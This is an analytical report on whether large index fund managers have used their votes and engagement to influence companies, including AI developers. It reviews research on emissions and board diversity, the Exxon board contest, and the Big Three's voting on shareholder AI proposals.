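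Tallarita's *Fiduciary Deadlock* argues that portfolio primacy sets the duties of fund managers, company directors and controlling shareholders against each other, and that it can't achieve ambitious goals under current law. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock also start from the view that corporate law expects directors to focus on their own company. In a reply, also called *Systematic Stewardship* (2023), Gordon accepts that present institutions and politics limit what managers can do, but says Kahan and Rock overlook how much law and practice have already changed.

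James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued in a Delaware court that Meta's directors should run the company for its diversified owners, who suffer when Meta harms the rest of the economy. In 2024, the court refused to require this. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), directors may still choose to consider those owners' interests when they set strategy, and the judge described ways for a company to bind itself to do so. Universal owners can therefore ask a board for restraint but can't expect a court to order it.

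The managers have not adopted the theory. In December 2021 the Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit, submitted a proposal asking BlackRock to put the health of the whole portfolio ahead of individual companies' profits in its stewardship. BlackRock's board opposed the proposal, and it failed.

### Did index managers reduce carbon emissions?

Even without the theory, managers might act as it predicts. Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World*, using emissions data for companies in 24 countries from 2005 to 2018. José Azar also co-wrote the airline study.

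The study used the managers' own reports of which companies they had engaged with by phone or in person. In periods of six months to a year in 2018 and 2019, BlackRock spoke with 1,458 companies, State Street with 686 and Vanguard with 356, or between 3% and 9% of the companies each one held. The managers were more likely to contact companies with high emissions. Emissions made no difference to which companies they contacted about other subjects.

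Ormazabal and colleagues then compared each company with itself over time, to see whether its emissions fell after the Big Three's combined stake rose. They allowed for company size, profits, debt and other features, and for changes that affected all companies in the same year. Among members of the MSCI World Index, which covers large companies in rich countries, an increase of 2.1 percentage points in the Big Three's stake (one standard deviation) was followed by emissions about 2% lower. Several details suggest that the managers' influence was responsible:

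- The link appeared only where the Big Three owned more than about 3 to 4% of the company.
- It was stronger at the companies they were most likely to contact.
- It grew as each manager made stronger public commitments on the environment.
- Other institutional investors' stakes, taken together, showed no such link.

BlackRock and State Street account for most of the effect. Vanguard, the last of the three to take up the issue, shows little or no effect in the main test.

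A rising stake could still be a sign of something else that lowers emissions. Ormazabal and colleagues therefore looked for changes in ownership that were close to random. Each year the index firm FTSE Russell puts the 1,000 largest American companies in one index and the next 2,000 in another. Index funds buy much more of the company ranked 1,001st than of the one ranked 1,000th, because it is among the largest in its index while the other is among the smallest in its own. A small movement in share prices can decide which index a company near the cutoff joins.

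Companies just inside the smaller index had Big Three stakes almost one percentage point higher than similar companies just outside it. The estimates imply that each extra point reduced emissions by roughly 5 to 7%, compared with about 1% in the main test. Ormazabal and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because smaller American companies are easier to influence, though part of it could be error. They also say that their evidence doesn't prove the Big Three caused the reductions. The evidence for some influence is good, but the 5 to 7% estimate is hard to believe.

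Even a real 2% reduction might not have cost the companies much. Ormazabal and colleagues list measures such as efficient light bulbs, better delivery routes and Starbucks' strawless lids, and several of these save money. A company can also lower its emissions by selling a dirty plant, which leaves the world's total unchanged. An AI company could respond to pressure in the same way by moving a risky project to a private partner.

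Tallarita adds that many investors press for lower emissions because they expect regulation or a change in customer demand. Those are risks to the polluting company itself, so a shareholder who owned nothing else would worry about them too. The study can't distinguish concern about these risks from concern for the rest of the portfolio.

### The campaign for women on boards

The best evidence that the Big Three can change many companies at once is their campaign to put more women on boards. In 2016, women held 13.1% of board seats at American public companies. On March 7, 2017, State Street announced that it would vote against directors at companies that failed to add women. BlackRock and Vanguard soon made similar announcements. By 2019, women held 19.7% of the seats.

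The managers carried out the threat. In 2017, State Street voted against nearly 70% of the directors who led the search for new board members at companies with all-male boards, up from about 20%. BlackRock's opposition to the directors it targeted rose from about 7% to nearly 30% by 2019, and Vanguard's from about 9% to 18%.

*The Big Three and Board Gender Diversity* (Gormley, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much of the increase came from this pressure. It compared companies by the share the Big Three owned in December 2016, before the campaign began. Companies in which the Big Three held larger stakes added more women to their boards afterwards, as expected if the campaign worked. A stake 8.6 percentage points larger (one standard deviation) was associated with about one extra woman a year for every ten companies. There was no such link in the years before the campaign.

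The timing is the most convincing evidence that the campaigns had an effect. Larger State Street stakes predicted more women on boards in 2017, but larger BlackRock stakes did so only from 2018, after BlackRock had changed its voting guidelines. State Street's influence was also greatest at companies with no women on their boards, which it had targeted. The #MeToo movement began in October 2017 and could have affected large companies most, so Gormley and colleagues allowed for different trends by company size and industry, which reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. They attribute 35% to 59% of the increase in women's share of board seats to the campaigns.

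The new directors also had some influence. At companies where the Big Three held larger stakes, women became more likely to chair board committees. Gormley and colleagues found that companies had recruited women by looking beyond the chief executive's acquaintances and asking less often for experience in that role.

Directors had personal reasons to give in. Those whom any of the Big Three voted against in 2017 or 2018 held an average of 1.51 board seats in 2016 and 1.32 in 2019, a larger drop than other directors had. The votes rarely removed anyone, but they may have made a director less attractive to other boards. Or directors at badly run companies may have lost seats for other reasons.

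At companies with dual-class shares, the estimated effect of the campaign was half as large and not statistically significant. Only 6.7% of the sample had such shares, too few for a firm conclusion, but the effect should be weaker at these companies if the threat depends on votes. This suggests that a similar campaign might have less influence on Alphabet or Meta, which also have dual-class shares.

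The campaign shows that index managers can get results cheaply when they apply one simple rule to thousands of companies. It is weaker evidence for universal-owner theory, because the managers said more diverse boards would make each company more valuable, and nobody expected a new director to reduce one company's profits to benefit the others.

### Exxon's board in 2021

BlackRock had already voted against two Exxon directors in 2017 because the company didn't allow board members to discuss climate strategy with shareholders. Exxon then gave way, dropping both that policy and its opposition to reporting on climate risk.

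Four years later, a new investment fund called Engine No. 1 went much further. It nominated four candidates for Exxon's 12-member board and argued that the company had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. The fund owned only 0.02% of the shares. Individuals reportedly owned about 40%, and Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021) notes that such shareholders usually support management. The Big Three owned a little over 20%, based on figures in Morningstar's *Exxon Battle Was About More Than Board Seats* (2021).

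BlackRock voted for three of the candidates, Vanguard voted for two, and State Street supported at least two. Three candidates won seats: Gregory Goff, a refining industry veteran; Kaisa Hietala, a renewable-energy expert; and Alexander Karsner, a former energy official who worked at Alphabet's research lab X (Argus Media, *ExxonMobil loses third board seat to activist*, 2021).

Exxon was unusually vulnerable. It had lost $22 billion in 2020 and had dropped out of the Dow Jones Industrial Average after 92 years. Investors who didn't care about the climate had reason to want new directors, and Engine No. 1 aimed much of its case at them. According to ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock and Vanguard Played Key Roles in Exxon's Shareholder Proxy Vote* (2021), BlackRock justified its votes in similar terms, saying that Exxon had to do more to limit the effect of climate risk on "long-term shareholder value",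 by which it meant Exxon's value.

The new directors were a quarter of the board, and the company's main business changed very little. In January 2022 Exxon set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The goal excludes the much larger emissions from customers who burn its fuel. In 2023 Exxon agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large Texas oil producer, for about $60 billion. Exxon's output grew from the equivalent of 3.7 million barrels of oil a day in 2021 to 4.3 million in 2024, partly because of that purchase. In January 2024 it sued two investors to keep their climate proposal off the ballot, and they withdrew the proposal.

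Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised oil prices in the meantime, which made drilling more profitable and a different strategy harder to justify. The contest may have had some effect, since Exxon might have expanded even faster with its old board. But the three new directors did not turn the company away from oil while prices were high. An AI company's board would face the same temptation if its most dangerous models were also its most profitable.

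The contest also depended on somebody willing to start it. With 0.02% of Exxon, Engine No. 1 would receive $200 of every $1 million it added to the company's value, so it would have had to raise that value by $50 billion to earn back the cost of a $10 million campaign. Diversified investors receive far more of the benefit, but Coffee, in *The Coming Shift in Shareholder Activism*, observes that they are reluctant to lead or pay for campaigns, or to join groups. He also thinks that activist hedge funds make poor leaders when the aim is to reduce risks to the whole market. As a result, nobody may launch such a campaign even if many investors want it.

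### Would an AI-safety request have the same advantages?

The campaign for women on boards was easy to run because anyone could count the women. Some AI-safety requests are almost as simple. A manager could ask whether a company lets independent experts test its most capable models before release, whether it publishes the results, and whether a board committee is responsible for the risks. Asking a company not to release a model until it is safe would be much harder, because the manager would have to judge the safety evidence itself. Companies could also comply with the simple requests in name only, for example by commissioning a weak test, which would be harder to do with a request to appoint a woman to the board.

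A threat to vote against directors would be credible at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, where every share has one vote. The managers could announce that they will oppose the head of the responsible committee at any company that refuses outside testing, much as State Street did with boards that had no women. Since 2022, federal rules have also let shareholders choose individual candidates from both sides on a single ballot, so a fund that campaigned on AI as Engine No. 1 did on climate at Exxon would find it easier to win one or two board seats. But it would need investors who were already unhappy, and Nvidia's shareholders have made an enormous amount of money, whereas Exxon's had lost a lot.

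Index managers would probably have less political support for pressing AI companies than they had on board diversity and emissions. By the time State Street acted, pension funds, regulators and a president had already called for more women on boards. The link between Big Three ownership and emissions appeared mainly in the later years of the data, after most governments had signed the Paris climate agreement. The managers have since become much less willing to support environmental and social proposals. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, so a manager who asked American companies to slow down would risk being accused of helping China. A request for safety tests would be easier to defend, especially after a serious accident or if insurers and business customers also asked for them.

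The Big Three's past successes are least useful to AI campaigners as precedents for expensive requests. A new director or a strawless lid costs a large company almost nothing. Outside testing is also cheap, provided that the company doesn't have to delay a launch when a model fails. If such a request reduced AI companies' value by 0.1%, it would have to prevent a loss of only 0.05% in the rest of the portfolio to break even, and a manager could reasonably support it just to protect the AI companies from lawsuits and lost customers. Universal-owner theory matters for more expensive requests, such as a six-month delay that costs an AI company 5% of its value and mostly protects others. None of the Big Three's successes involved a request nearly that expensive.

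## How have the three managers voted on AI?

Nearly all the AI proposals that shareholders have voted on ask for little, usually a report, but the Big Three have opposed almost all of them. Of 15 AI proposals that came to a vote between December 2023 and March 2025, BlackRock supported one, and Vanguard and State Street supported none. Three of the 15, at Microsoft, Apple and Netflix, would probably have won a majority if just Vanguard and State Street had supported them. The managers usually reply that such proposals are redundant or too prescriptive. This is true of some, but many other large managers supported most of the same proposals.

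### What shareholders have asked for

In *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Makinde and Lee (2026) count about 55 AI proposals that shareholders filed in the United States and Canada in 2024 and 2025. They work for SHARE, a Canadian nonprofit that files such proposals itself. Some of the proposals they counted never reached a vote because the company made concessions first. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, withdrew its proposals at Disney and Comcast after reaching agreements with both.

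The AFL-CIO also had the best early results. In 2024 it asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they use AI, how their boards oversee it and which ethical guidelines they follow. The proposal won 38% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix. Glass Lewis thinks campaigners chose media companies because Hollywood's actors and writers had gone on strike in 2023, partly over AI.

The first big campaign at the companies that build the largest models was about misinformation. Open MIC and the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta for annual reports on the misinformation that their generative AI could create or spread. Support was 21% at Microsoft in December 2023, then 18% at Alphabet and 17% at Meta in 2024. *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025) puts support at 46% at Alphabet and 54% at Meta when founders and other insiders are excluded. In 2026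 Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, asked Alphabet for an outside assessment of the same problem. Its proposal got 9.3% of the vote, or about 29% without the shares that carry ten votes each, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*.

The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, has been the most persistent campaigner on training data. It asks companies to report on the risks of improperly using other people's data to develop AI, including risks to "public welfare". Its 2026 proposals got 12.3% of the vote at Alphabet and 10.2% at Meta, almost exactly the same as a year earlier. A proposal on the same subject got 10.8% at Amazon in 2025, according to PRI's *Report on data usage oversight in AI offerings at AMAZON.COM, INC*, and another got 36% at Microsoft in December 2024.

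Human rights was the most common subject in Makinde and Lee's count, with 14 proposals. Several concern advertising. In 2024 shareholders asked Alphabet and Meta to assess how AI-targeted advertising affects human rights, and in 2025 SHARE brought the Alphabet proposal back, asking for an independent third party to do the assessment. Other proposals concern sales of AI to armies and governments. TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-Elect Entire Board* reports 562 million votes for a 2025 proposal on human-rights checks in conflict zones. That was about 4.5% of the total. Similar requests have received much more support from Microsoft's shareholders.

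Proposals about board oversight have done worse. In 2024 shareholders asked Alphabet to make its audit committee responsible for AI, and 7% of votes were in favour. SHARE made a similar request in 2026 on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan and got 3.7%. Alphabet answered that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the one case in which a proposal led the company to act. A lawsuit is the likelier cause, since Alphabet had promised such a committee earlier in 2025 to settle shareholders' claims about its antitrust troubles.

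The best-supported AI proposals at Amazon ask how the company will meet its climate commitments while its data centres use more electricity. The 2025 version got 20.1% of the vote, the highest of any shareholder proposal at Amazon that year, and GeekWire reports that Amazon had tried to keep it off the ballot. In 2026 the nonprofit As You Sow and several religious and ethical investors made the same request to Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. All three companies replied that they already publish relevant climate information. Kelly Poole of As You Sow told Raimonde (2026), in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, that the ultimate aim is more clean energy to power AI, so even complete success would not make the models safer.

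| Support by year of meeting | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, Microsoft | 21% | 19% | | |
| Misinformation, Alphabet | | 18% | | 9.3% |
| Misinformation, Meta | | 17% | | |
| Training data, Microsoft | | 36% | | |
| Training data, Alphabet | | | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Training data, Meta | | | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Training data, Amazon | | | 10.8% | |
| Advertising and human rights, Alphabet | | 19% | 14.3% | |
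| Advertising and human rights, Meta | | 14% | | |
| Customers' human-rights abuses, Microsoft | | | over 26% | vote on December 8 |
| AI in audit committee's charter, Alphabet | | 7% | | 3.7% |
| Data-centre energy, Amazon | | | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Data-centre energy, Alphabet | | | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Data-centre energy, Meta | | | | 6.9% |

Campaigners seem not to have targeted Nvidia with AI proposals. Nvidia received none of the 15 in Stewart and Meng's list, and none of the eight that Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) found on company ballots by late May. This is surprising, because Nvidia is so central to AI and has no controlling founder.

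### Has support really collapsed?

Glass Lewis calculates that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The real fall is probably smaller. Stewart and Meng list six AI proposals at those companies in 2024, which averaged 14% support, and none got more than 19%. Glass Lewis includes proposals only indirectly related to AI, and some of those must have received more support.

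One odd result may also make the 2026 average too low. Glass Lewis reports that a proposal for an AI advisory council at Amazon got 0.001% of the vote. But Amazon's proxy statement listed only four shareholder proposals, none for the council, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc*. Barchart's *Amazon.com Shareholders Back Board as Jassy Touts AI, AWS Growth* reports that Joan Morris, an Amazon warehouse worker in Georgia, proposed it from the floor of the meeting and wanted the council to be made up mainly of hourly and frontline workers.

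By then almost every large shareholder had already voted by proxy, on a form that didn't mention the council. The company chooses the people who hold those proxies, and they normally decide how to vote on any new item raised at the meeting. Amazon opposed the council, so the 0.001% probably counts only the handful of shareholders who voted during the meeting, and it isn't evidence of what the Big Three or anyone else thought of the idea. If Glass Lewis averaged about ten proposals, including this one, leaving it out would raise the 2026 average from 7.6% to about 8.4%.

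Between 2024 and 2026, support at Alphabet fell by about half for proposals on misinformation and on board oversight, the two subjects that its shareholders voted on in both years. Support for the proposals on training data and data-centre energy hardly changed between 2025 and 2026.

Advice from ISS probably explains part of the fall. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) reports that ISS recommended voting for 43% of environmental and social proposals in 2024, 10% in 2025 and 13% in 2026. In 2026 ISS backed the training-data proposals at Alphabet and Meta and opposed the Alphabet proposals on misinformation and board oversight. The training-data proposals got more support, although investors who ignore ISS may simply have liked them more.

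### How the Big Three voted

Stewart and Meng looked up how 35 asset managers voted on the 15 proposals they studied. BlackRock voted for one, or 7%. Vanguard and State Street supported none, as did Dimensional, Dodge & Cox and Goldman Sachs. The other American managers varied widely, and MFS, Fidelity and Principal each supported more than 70%. Average support was 30% among the 20 American managers and 77% among the 15 European ones.

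Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, was one of the least supportive European managers, but it still backed between 40% and 60% of the proposals. Legal & General, a large British manager that runs many index funds, backed more. Geode, which manages Fidelity's index funds, supported more AI proposals than BlackRock did. Running index funds evidently doesn't force a manager to vote against AI proposals.

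The Big Three's opposition probably changed three results. Assuming average holdings for an S&P 500 company and 80% turnout, Vanguard and State Street together cast about 16.5% of the votes at Apple and Netflix. At Microsoft, where they own slightly more, they cast about 17%. Adding those votes to the other side gives the following results.

| Proposal | Actual support | If Vanguard and State Street had voted for it |
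|---|---|---|
| Netflix, report on AI use and oversight (June 2024) | 43% | about 60% |
| Apple, report on AI use and ethics (February 2024) | 38% | about 54% |
| Microsoft, report on training data (December 2024) | 36% | about 53% |

BlackRock is missing from this calculation because it may have supported one of the three proposals. If it opposed all of them, adding its votes would have made the majorities larger. The results would have been only advisory, but the boards of Apple, Netflix and Microsoft would have had to explain themselves to their shareholders.

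Zuckerberg's votes would have defeated the misinformation proposal at Meta however the Big Three voted. Independent shareholders, a group that excludes him, cast 54% of their votes for it, even though Vanguard and State Street voted against it. Without those two managers, support among the remaining independent votes would have been roughly two thirds.

In 2025, Vanguard considered 241 environmental and social proposals at American companies and supported none of them (Morrison 2026, *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report*). These would include the AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in the spring and the human-rights proposals at Microsoft in December.

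The 2026 vote totals limit how the managers could have voted. The Big Three cast about 23% of Amazon's votes, so they can't all have supported a data-centre proposal that got 18.4%. At Alphabet, they control about 1.06 billion votes, so they can't all have supported the proposal on board oversight, which got only 461 million. They could in theory have backed the training-data proposal, which got 1.51 billion. If they opposed it, and all the ten-vote shares were voted against it too, Alphabet's other shareholders cast just over half their votes in favour.

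The managers haven't used director elections to press Amazon on AI either. In 2026 a group of union-backed investors campaigned against members of Amazon's governance committee for keeping proposals off the ballot, including one on responsible AI. Westcott reports that the directors won between 90% and 94% of the vote, so the managers must have cast most of their votes for them.

### Microsoft's vote on December 8

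The next test is the vote on Proposal 5 at Microsoft's annual meeting on December 8, 2026. The proposal asks the company to report on how well it checks whether customers, such as armed forces, use its AI and cloud services to violate human rights or the laws of war. The lead filer is a Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, joined by 55 other shareholders. Together they own more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, up from $80 million among 60 filers a year earlier, but still far less than the Big Three own.

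The filers' case rests mainly on the war in Gaza. Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which supports the proposal, argues in *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) that Microsoft's first review failed to identify misuse of its technology by the Israeli military. After press reports, a second review found that the military had stored mass-surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft published a summary of that review in June 2026, but the filers complain that it omits the methods and doesn't address whether the data helped to choose targets. They also cite Microsoft's work for a Chinese surveillance company and for American immigration enforcement.

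The same proposal got more than 26% of the vote in December 2025, and another, on data centres in countries with poor human-rights records, including Saudi Arabia, got more than 27%. The Big Three cast about 27.5% of Microsoft's votes at 80% turnout, so they can't all have supported either proposal. If all three opposed the first proposal in 2025 and nobody else changes their vote, their support would lift it to about 54%. Support from Vanguard and State Street alone would bring it to 43%.

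Given the managers' record, a switch by any of them would be a surprise. But this proposal is the closest Microsoft's shareholders have come to asking who may use the company's AI and for what. The Big Three's votes could be enough to pass it.

### The wider retreat from environmental and social proposals

The Big Three's opposition to AI proposals is part of a much larger fall in their support for environmental and social proposals. BlackRock supported more than 40% of these proposals in 2021 and less than 2% in 2025, with 7% in 2023 and 4% in 2024 according to ESG Dive. Vanguard's support fell from 12% in the year to June 2022 to 2% the next year, according to Pension Policy International's *Vanguard support for ESG shareholder proposals down from last proxy year* (2023), and then to none in 2024 and 2025. State Street kept up moderate support until 2024, when it made its first big cut.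 Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *ESG Shareholder Resolutions* (2024) noted that the firm had not yet explained the cut.

These managers once voted very differently at the same companies. InvestmentNews' *Support for ESG votes from BlackRock, State Street moderate at best* reports an earlier Morningstar analysis of 100 important votes, including some at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. State Street backed 60% of the social proposals, BlackRock 55% and Vanguard 27%. AI proposals began to reach ballots in significant numbers just as this support was disappearing. If campaigners had started three years earlier, some of their proposals would probably have passed.

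Vanguard attributes much of the fall in its support for shareholder proposals to the proposals themselves. In November 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made it harder for companies to exclude such proposals from a vote. The number of environmental and social proposals voted on at American companies in Vanguard's funds then rose from 290 to 359 in a year, and Vanguard thought many of the additional ones were poor. An increase in weak proposals would lower the percentage that any manager supported, even if its standards stayed the same.

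That can't be the full explanation, because the Big Three also cut their support for the stronger proposals. *Voting on ESG*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, covers only proposals that won significant support from other shareholders. BlackRock and Vanguard reduced their support for these in both 2023 and 2024, and State Street cut its support substantially in 2024, while European managers continued to support many of them. By 2025 the Big Three were backing 7.5% of all shareholder proposals at large and medium-sized American companies, including those on corporate governance. Eight European managers backed 46.7%, down from 60.3% two years earlier, according to the Forum.

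### Were the AI proposals badly written?

The managers rarely explain individual votes in detail. On the 2024 proposal about Alphabet's audit committee, BlackRock's entire published reason was that the "company already has policies in place to address these issues." Vanguard explained its Apple vote a little more, noting that the company planned to publish more about AI as its use in products developed. Vanguard argued that many proposals in the 2025 season were "overly prescriptive" or didn't concern financially material risks. It added that some companies had left "no gap" for a proposal to fill, as ESG Post's *Vanguard declines to back environmental and social proposals for second year running* reports.

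Some AI proposals deserve opposition. The request about Alphabet's audit committee would have dictated how the board divides work among its committees. Legal & General and Schroders opposed it too, because they thought the board's oversight was already adequate, and Glass Lewis adds that audit committees have too much to do. Another proposal, which asked Alphabet to report on whether its generative AI discriminates against religious or political views, got so little support (0.46%, according to PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI at Google Inc*) that the result needs no explanation specific to index managers.

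The complaint is much weaker for most of the others. In a typical AI proposal, shareholders ask for a report "at reasonable cost" that leaves out confidential information, and the board decides what goes in it. Stewart and Meng read managers' published reasons for opposing the 15 proposals. They found the usual objections, that existing disclosure was sufficient or that the proposal was too detailed, but no manager that dismissed the subject as immaterial. Investors who voted in favour often praised the company's existing disclosure but said more information would be useful.

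Vanguard's record is also too uniform to be explained by how the proposals were drafted. By Westcott's count, five proposals on political spending won majorities at American companies in 2025. Vanguard treats political spending as a social issue, so these must have been among the 241 proposals it didn't support. Its standard for supporting them was therefore higher than that of most other voters at those companies.

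The complaints are hard to satisfy together. If a proposal asks in general terms how a company manages AI risk, the company can point to its published principles, and the request is redundant. If a proposal asks for something the company doesn't do, such as a particular kind of outside test, it risks being prescriptive. Proposals that identify a specific failure and leave the remedy to the board fall in between. The Microsoft proposal fits that description fairly well. The filers say the company's own checks missed a serious misuse, which would mean its policies had a gap. The proposal asks for an assessment but doesn't tell Microsoft which customers to drop.

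A better defence of the votes, which the managers seldom make, is that a report on misinformation or training data may achieve very little. A manager with thousands of companies to watch could reasonably ignore requests that change nothing. But a manager who believed this would need some other way to influence AI companies, and the obvious one is private discussion.

### What the managers discuss in private

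All three managers revised their voting policies for 2026. They removed references to board diversity and now expect less disclosure about sustainability, according to Weil's *Updated for 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Vanguard groups its policies under four headings: board composition, oversight of strategy and risk, executive pay, and shareholder rights. AI fits most naturally under oversight of strategy and risk. In Vanguard's *US Regional Brief* (2024), directors said they were considering how their board committees should handle complicated risks, including AI.

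The team at Vanguard Portfolio Management does not try to dictate a company's strategy, and it does not use meetings to pursue public policy on social or environmental matters, which it regards as a job for elected officials. Under these rules, the team can ask a board how it would learn that a model was dangerous, but it would have more trouble asking the board to delay the model for the public's benefit.

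Neither of Vanguard's teams seems to have spoken with the main AI companies in early 2026. Vanguard (2026) lists 263 companies that the larger team, at Vanguard Capital Management, engaged with between January 12 and March 31. The list includes Intel, Dell, Samsung Electronics and Salesforce, but not Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Nvidia. Those five are also not on the smaller team's list of 118 companies.

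This is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta hold their annual meetings in May and June, so managers would often talk to them in April or May. Over all of 2025, the companies Vanguard engaged with made up 66% of its equity assets, according to its *2025 Investment Stewardship Annual Report*, so it clearly talks to many of the largest. Even when a company appears in the quarterly lists, outsiders learn only which of the four headings the discussion came under, and a discussion about dangerous models would get the same mark as one about a new factory.

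The lists also end before the incidents that AI labs disclosed later in 2026, so they can't show whether Vanguard asked Microsoft or Amazon about those incidents. These voting and engagement records show no response from any of the three managers. Even without votes at OpenAI or Anthropic, a manager could have asked the boards of Microsoft and Amazon, which have invested in the two labs, what they were doing about the risk.

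### Has anyone asked for a slower race?

No proposal described above asks a company to delay a model, limit its capabilities or stop training it, and none is about catastrophic risk. Makinde and Lee sort the proposals of 2024 and 2025 into four main themes: human rights, misinformation, disclosure and the environment. SHARE's 2026 proposal at Alphabet comes closest to a request about frontier development. According to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, it asked for formal oversight of "responsible development and deployment", but the risks it named were to the human rights of users and others.

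The Big Three have therefore probably never had to vote on whether an AI company should slow down. Their reasons for opposing the existing proposals suggest that they would vote no, since a limit on training is far more prescriptive than a report. A proposal for a board to publish the results of independent safety tests, with testers of the board's choosing, would be closer to what the managers say they want, but so were several of the reports they rejected.

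Some shareholders did change companies' AI plans in 2026, but they pushed for more AI. According to Westcott, the hedge fund Irenic Capital pressed Snap to adopt AI faster and cut costs. In April Snap announced it would lay off 16% of its staff and use more AI. Another hedge fund, Starboard Value, made similar demands at TripAdvisor and got four of the ten board seats.

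## What would a manager gain or lose by confronting an AI company?

An index manager that pressed Microsoft to make its AI safer would pay for the whole campaign, but its fees would bring it only a tiny fraction of any rise in Microsoft's value. The campaign could also drive away clients, and losing one large client would cost the manager more than a successful campaign would earn it. BlackRock also invests in data centres alongside Microsoft and Nvidia, which gives it another reason to be careful. Hiring a few AI experts would be cheap by comparison, so the main deterrent is probably the risk to the manager's other business.

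### A sliver of the gain

*Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) attributes index managers' behaviour to agency costs, the losses that arise when the people managing money have different incentives from its owners.

Suppose a manager holds $350 billion of a company's shares, roughly what Vanguard's Microsoft shares were worth at the end of 2025, and a campaign raises their value by 1%. Investors in its funds gain $3.5 billion. If the manager charges an annual fee of 0.05%, its revenue rises by $1.75 million a year.

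The manager collects that $1.75 million every year for as long as the increase lasts. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock objected that Bebchuk and Hirst had counted only one year of fees, but Bebchuk and Hirst replied that they had always used the present value of the whole stream. At the 10% discount rate in their example, $1.75 million a year forever is worth $17.5 million today, or 0.5% of what the investors gained.

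Investors would like the manager to keep spending on stewardship as long as each extra dollar earns them more than a dollar. But the manager pays that dollar out of its own fee income and keeps half a cent of every dollar investors gain, so it does best to stop when the next dollar would earn them less than $200. It could therefore skip plenty of stewardship that would earn investors more than it costs.

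Competition between index funds doesn't encourage managers to confront companies. If a campaign by Vanguard raises Microsoft's share price, every rival fund that tracks the S&P 500 gains just as much without paying for the campaign. Vanguard can't advertise a better return than its rivals, and if it raised its fee to recover the cost, its investors would earn less than theirs.

### How many people do the work

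BlackRock has a little over 60 people on the stewardship team for its index funds and 13 on the team for its active funds (BlackRock, 2026). In 2025 the index team voted at 12,389 companies, about 200 per person. If everyone on the team spent 1,800 hours a year on this work alone, each company would get less than nine hours. An outside vendor applies BlackRock's guidelines to routine ballot items, which leaves the team more time for the difficult ones.

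The team spoke with 1,811 companies, 413 of them more than once, and the company usually asked for the meeting. Vanguard's *2025 Annual Report Investment Stewardship* lists votes at 13,432 companies and discussions with 1,336. State Street's *Asset Stewardship Activity Report* lists more than 1,500 engagements for the year.

The nine-hour average is misleading for the big AI companies because the teams concentrate on their largest holdings, so time not spent on thousands of small companies can go to large ones such as Microsoft. BlackRock spoke with only 15% of the companies at which it voted, but those companies made up 64% of the value of its clients' shares.

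More time spent on engagement doesn't necessarily put more pressure on a company, though. BlackRock judges its engagements by whether they led to better-informed votes or a deeper understanding of the company. By that standard, a meeting could count as a success if BlackRock's team learned that a model was dangerous, even if the company then changed nothing. BlackRock also doesn't file shareholder proposals, nominate directors, campaign in public or announce its votes in advance. In 2025 it held no joint engagements with other shareholders, so it had no partners to share the cost of a campaign.

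### Why scale and competition might be enough

Fisch, Hamdani and Davidoff Solomon (2019) argue in *The New Titans of Wall Street* that index managers compete with active managers as well as with each other, which they think critics have misjudged. Savers can leave an index fund for either kind of fund on any day. An active manager who sees trouble at a company can sell its shares, but S&P 500 funds had to hold the energy company Enron while its stock lost more than 99% of its value. Index managers therefore have a reason to fix weaknesses that many companies share, such as poor cybersecurity. The same argument would apply to AI safety.

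Suppose that AI companies make up a third of an index fund but only a tenth of a cautious active fund. If an accident cut those companies' share prices by 30%, the index fund would lose 10% and the active fund 3%, and some savers would switch to the active fund. An index manager would therefore protect its own business by preventing the accident. But the index fund's larger stake also discourages its manager from seeking expensive precautions. A safety measure that took 5% off AI companies' value would cost the index fund 1.7% and the active fund 0.5%, before counting any benefit to their other holdings.

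Bebchuk and Hirst reply that people who choose index funds have mostly given up on beating the market, so they compare one index fund with another. Some active funds would also be more heavily invested in an improved company than the index is, so they would gain more from the improvement. These points weaken the competitive incentive but don't eliminate it, especially for a danger that could hit a third of the index at once.

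In *Index Funds and Corporate Governance: Let Shareholders Be Shareholders*, Kahan and Rock (2020) compare index managers with other real shareholders rather than with an ideal owner. Someone with $1 million of Microsoft stock gains $10,000 from a 1% rise, far less than the manager's $1.75 million a year. That shareholder therefore has much less reason to study the ballot.

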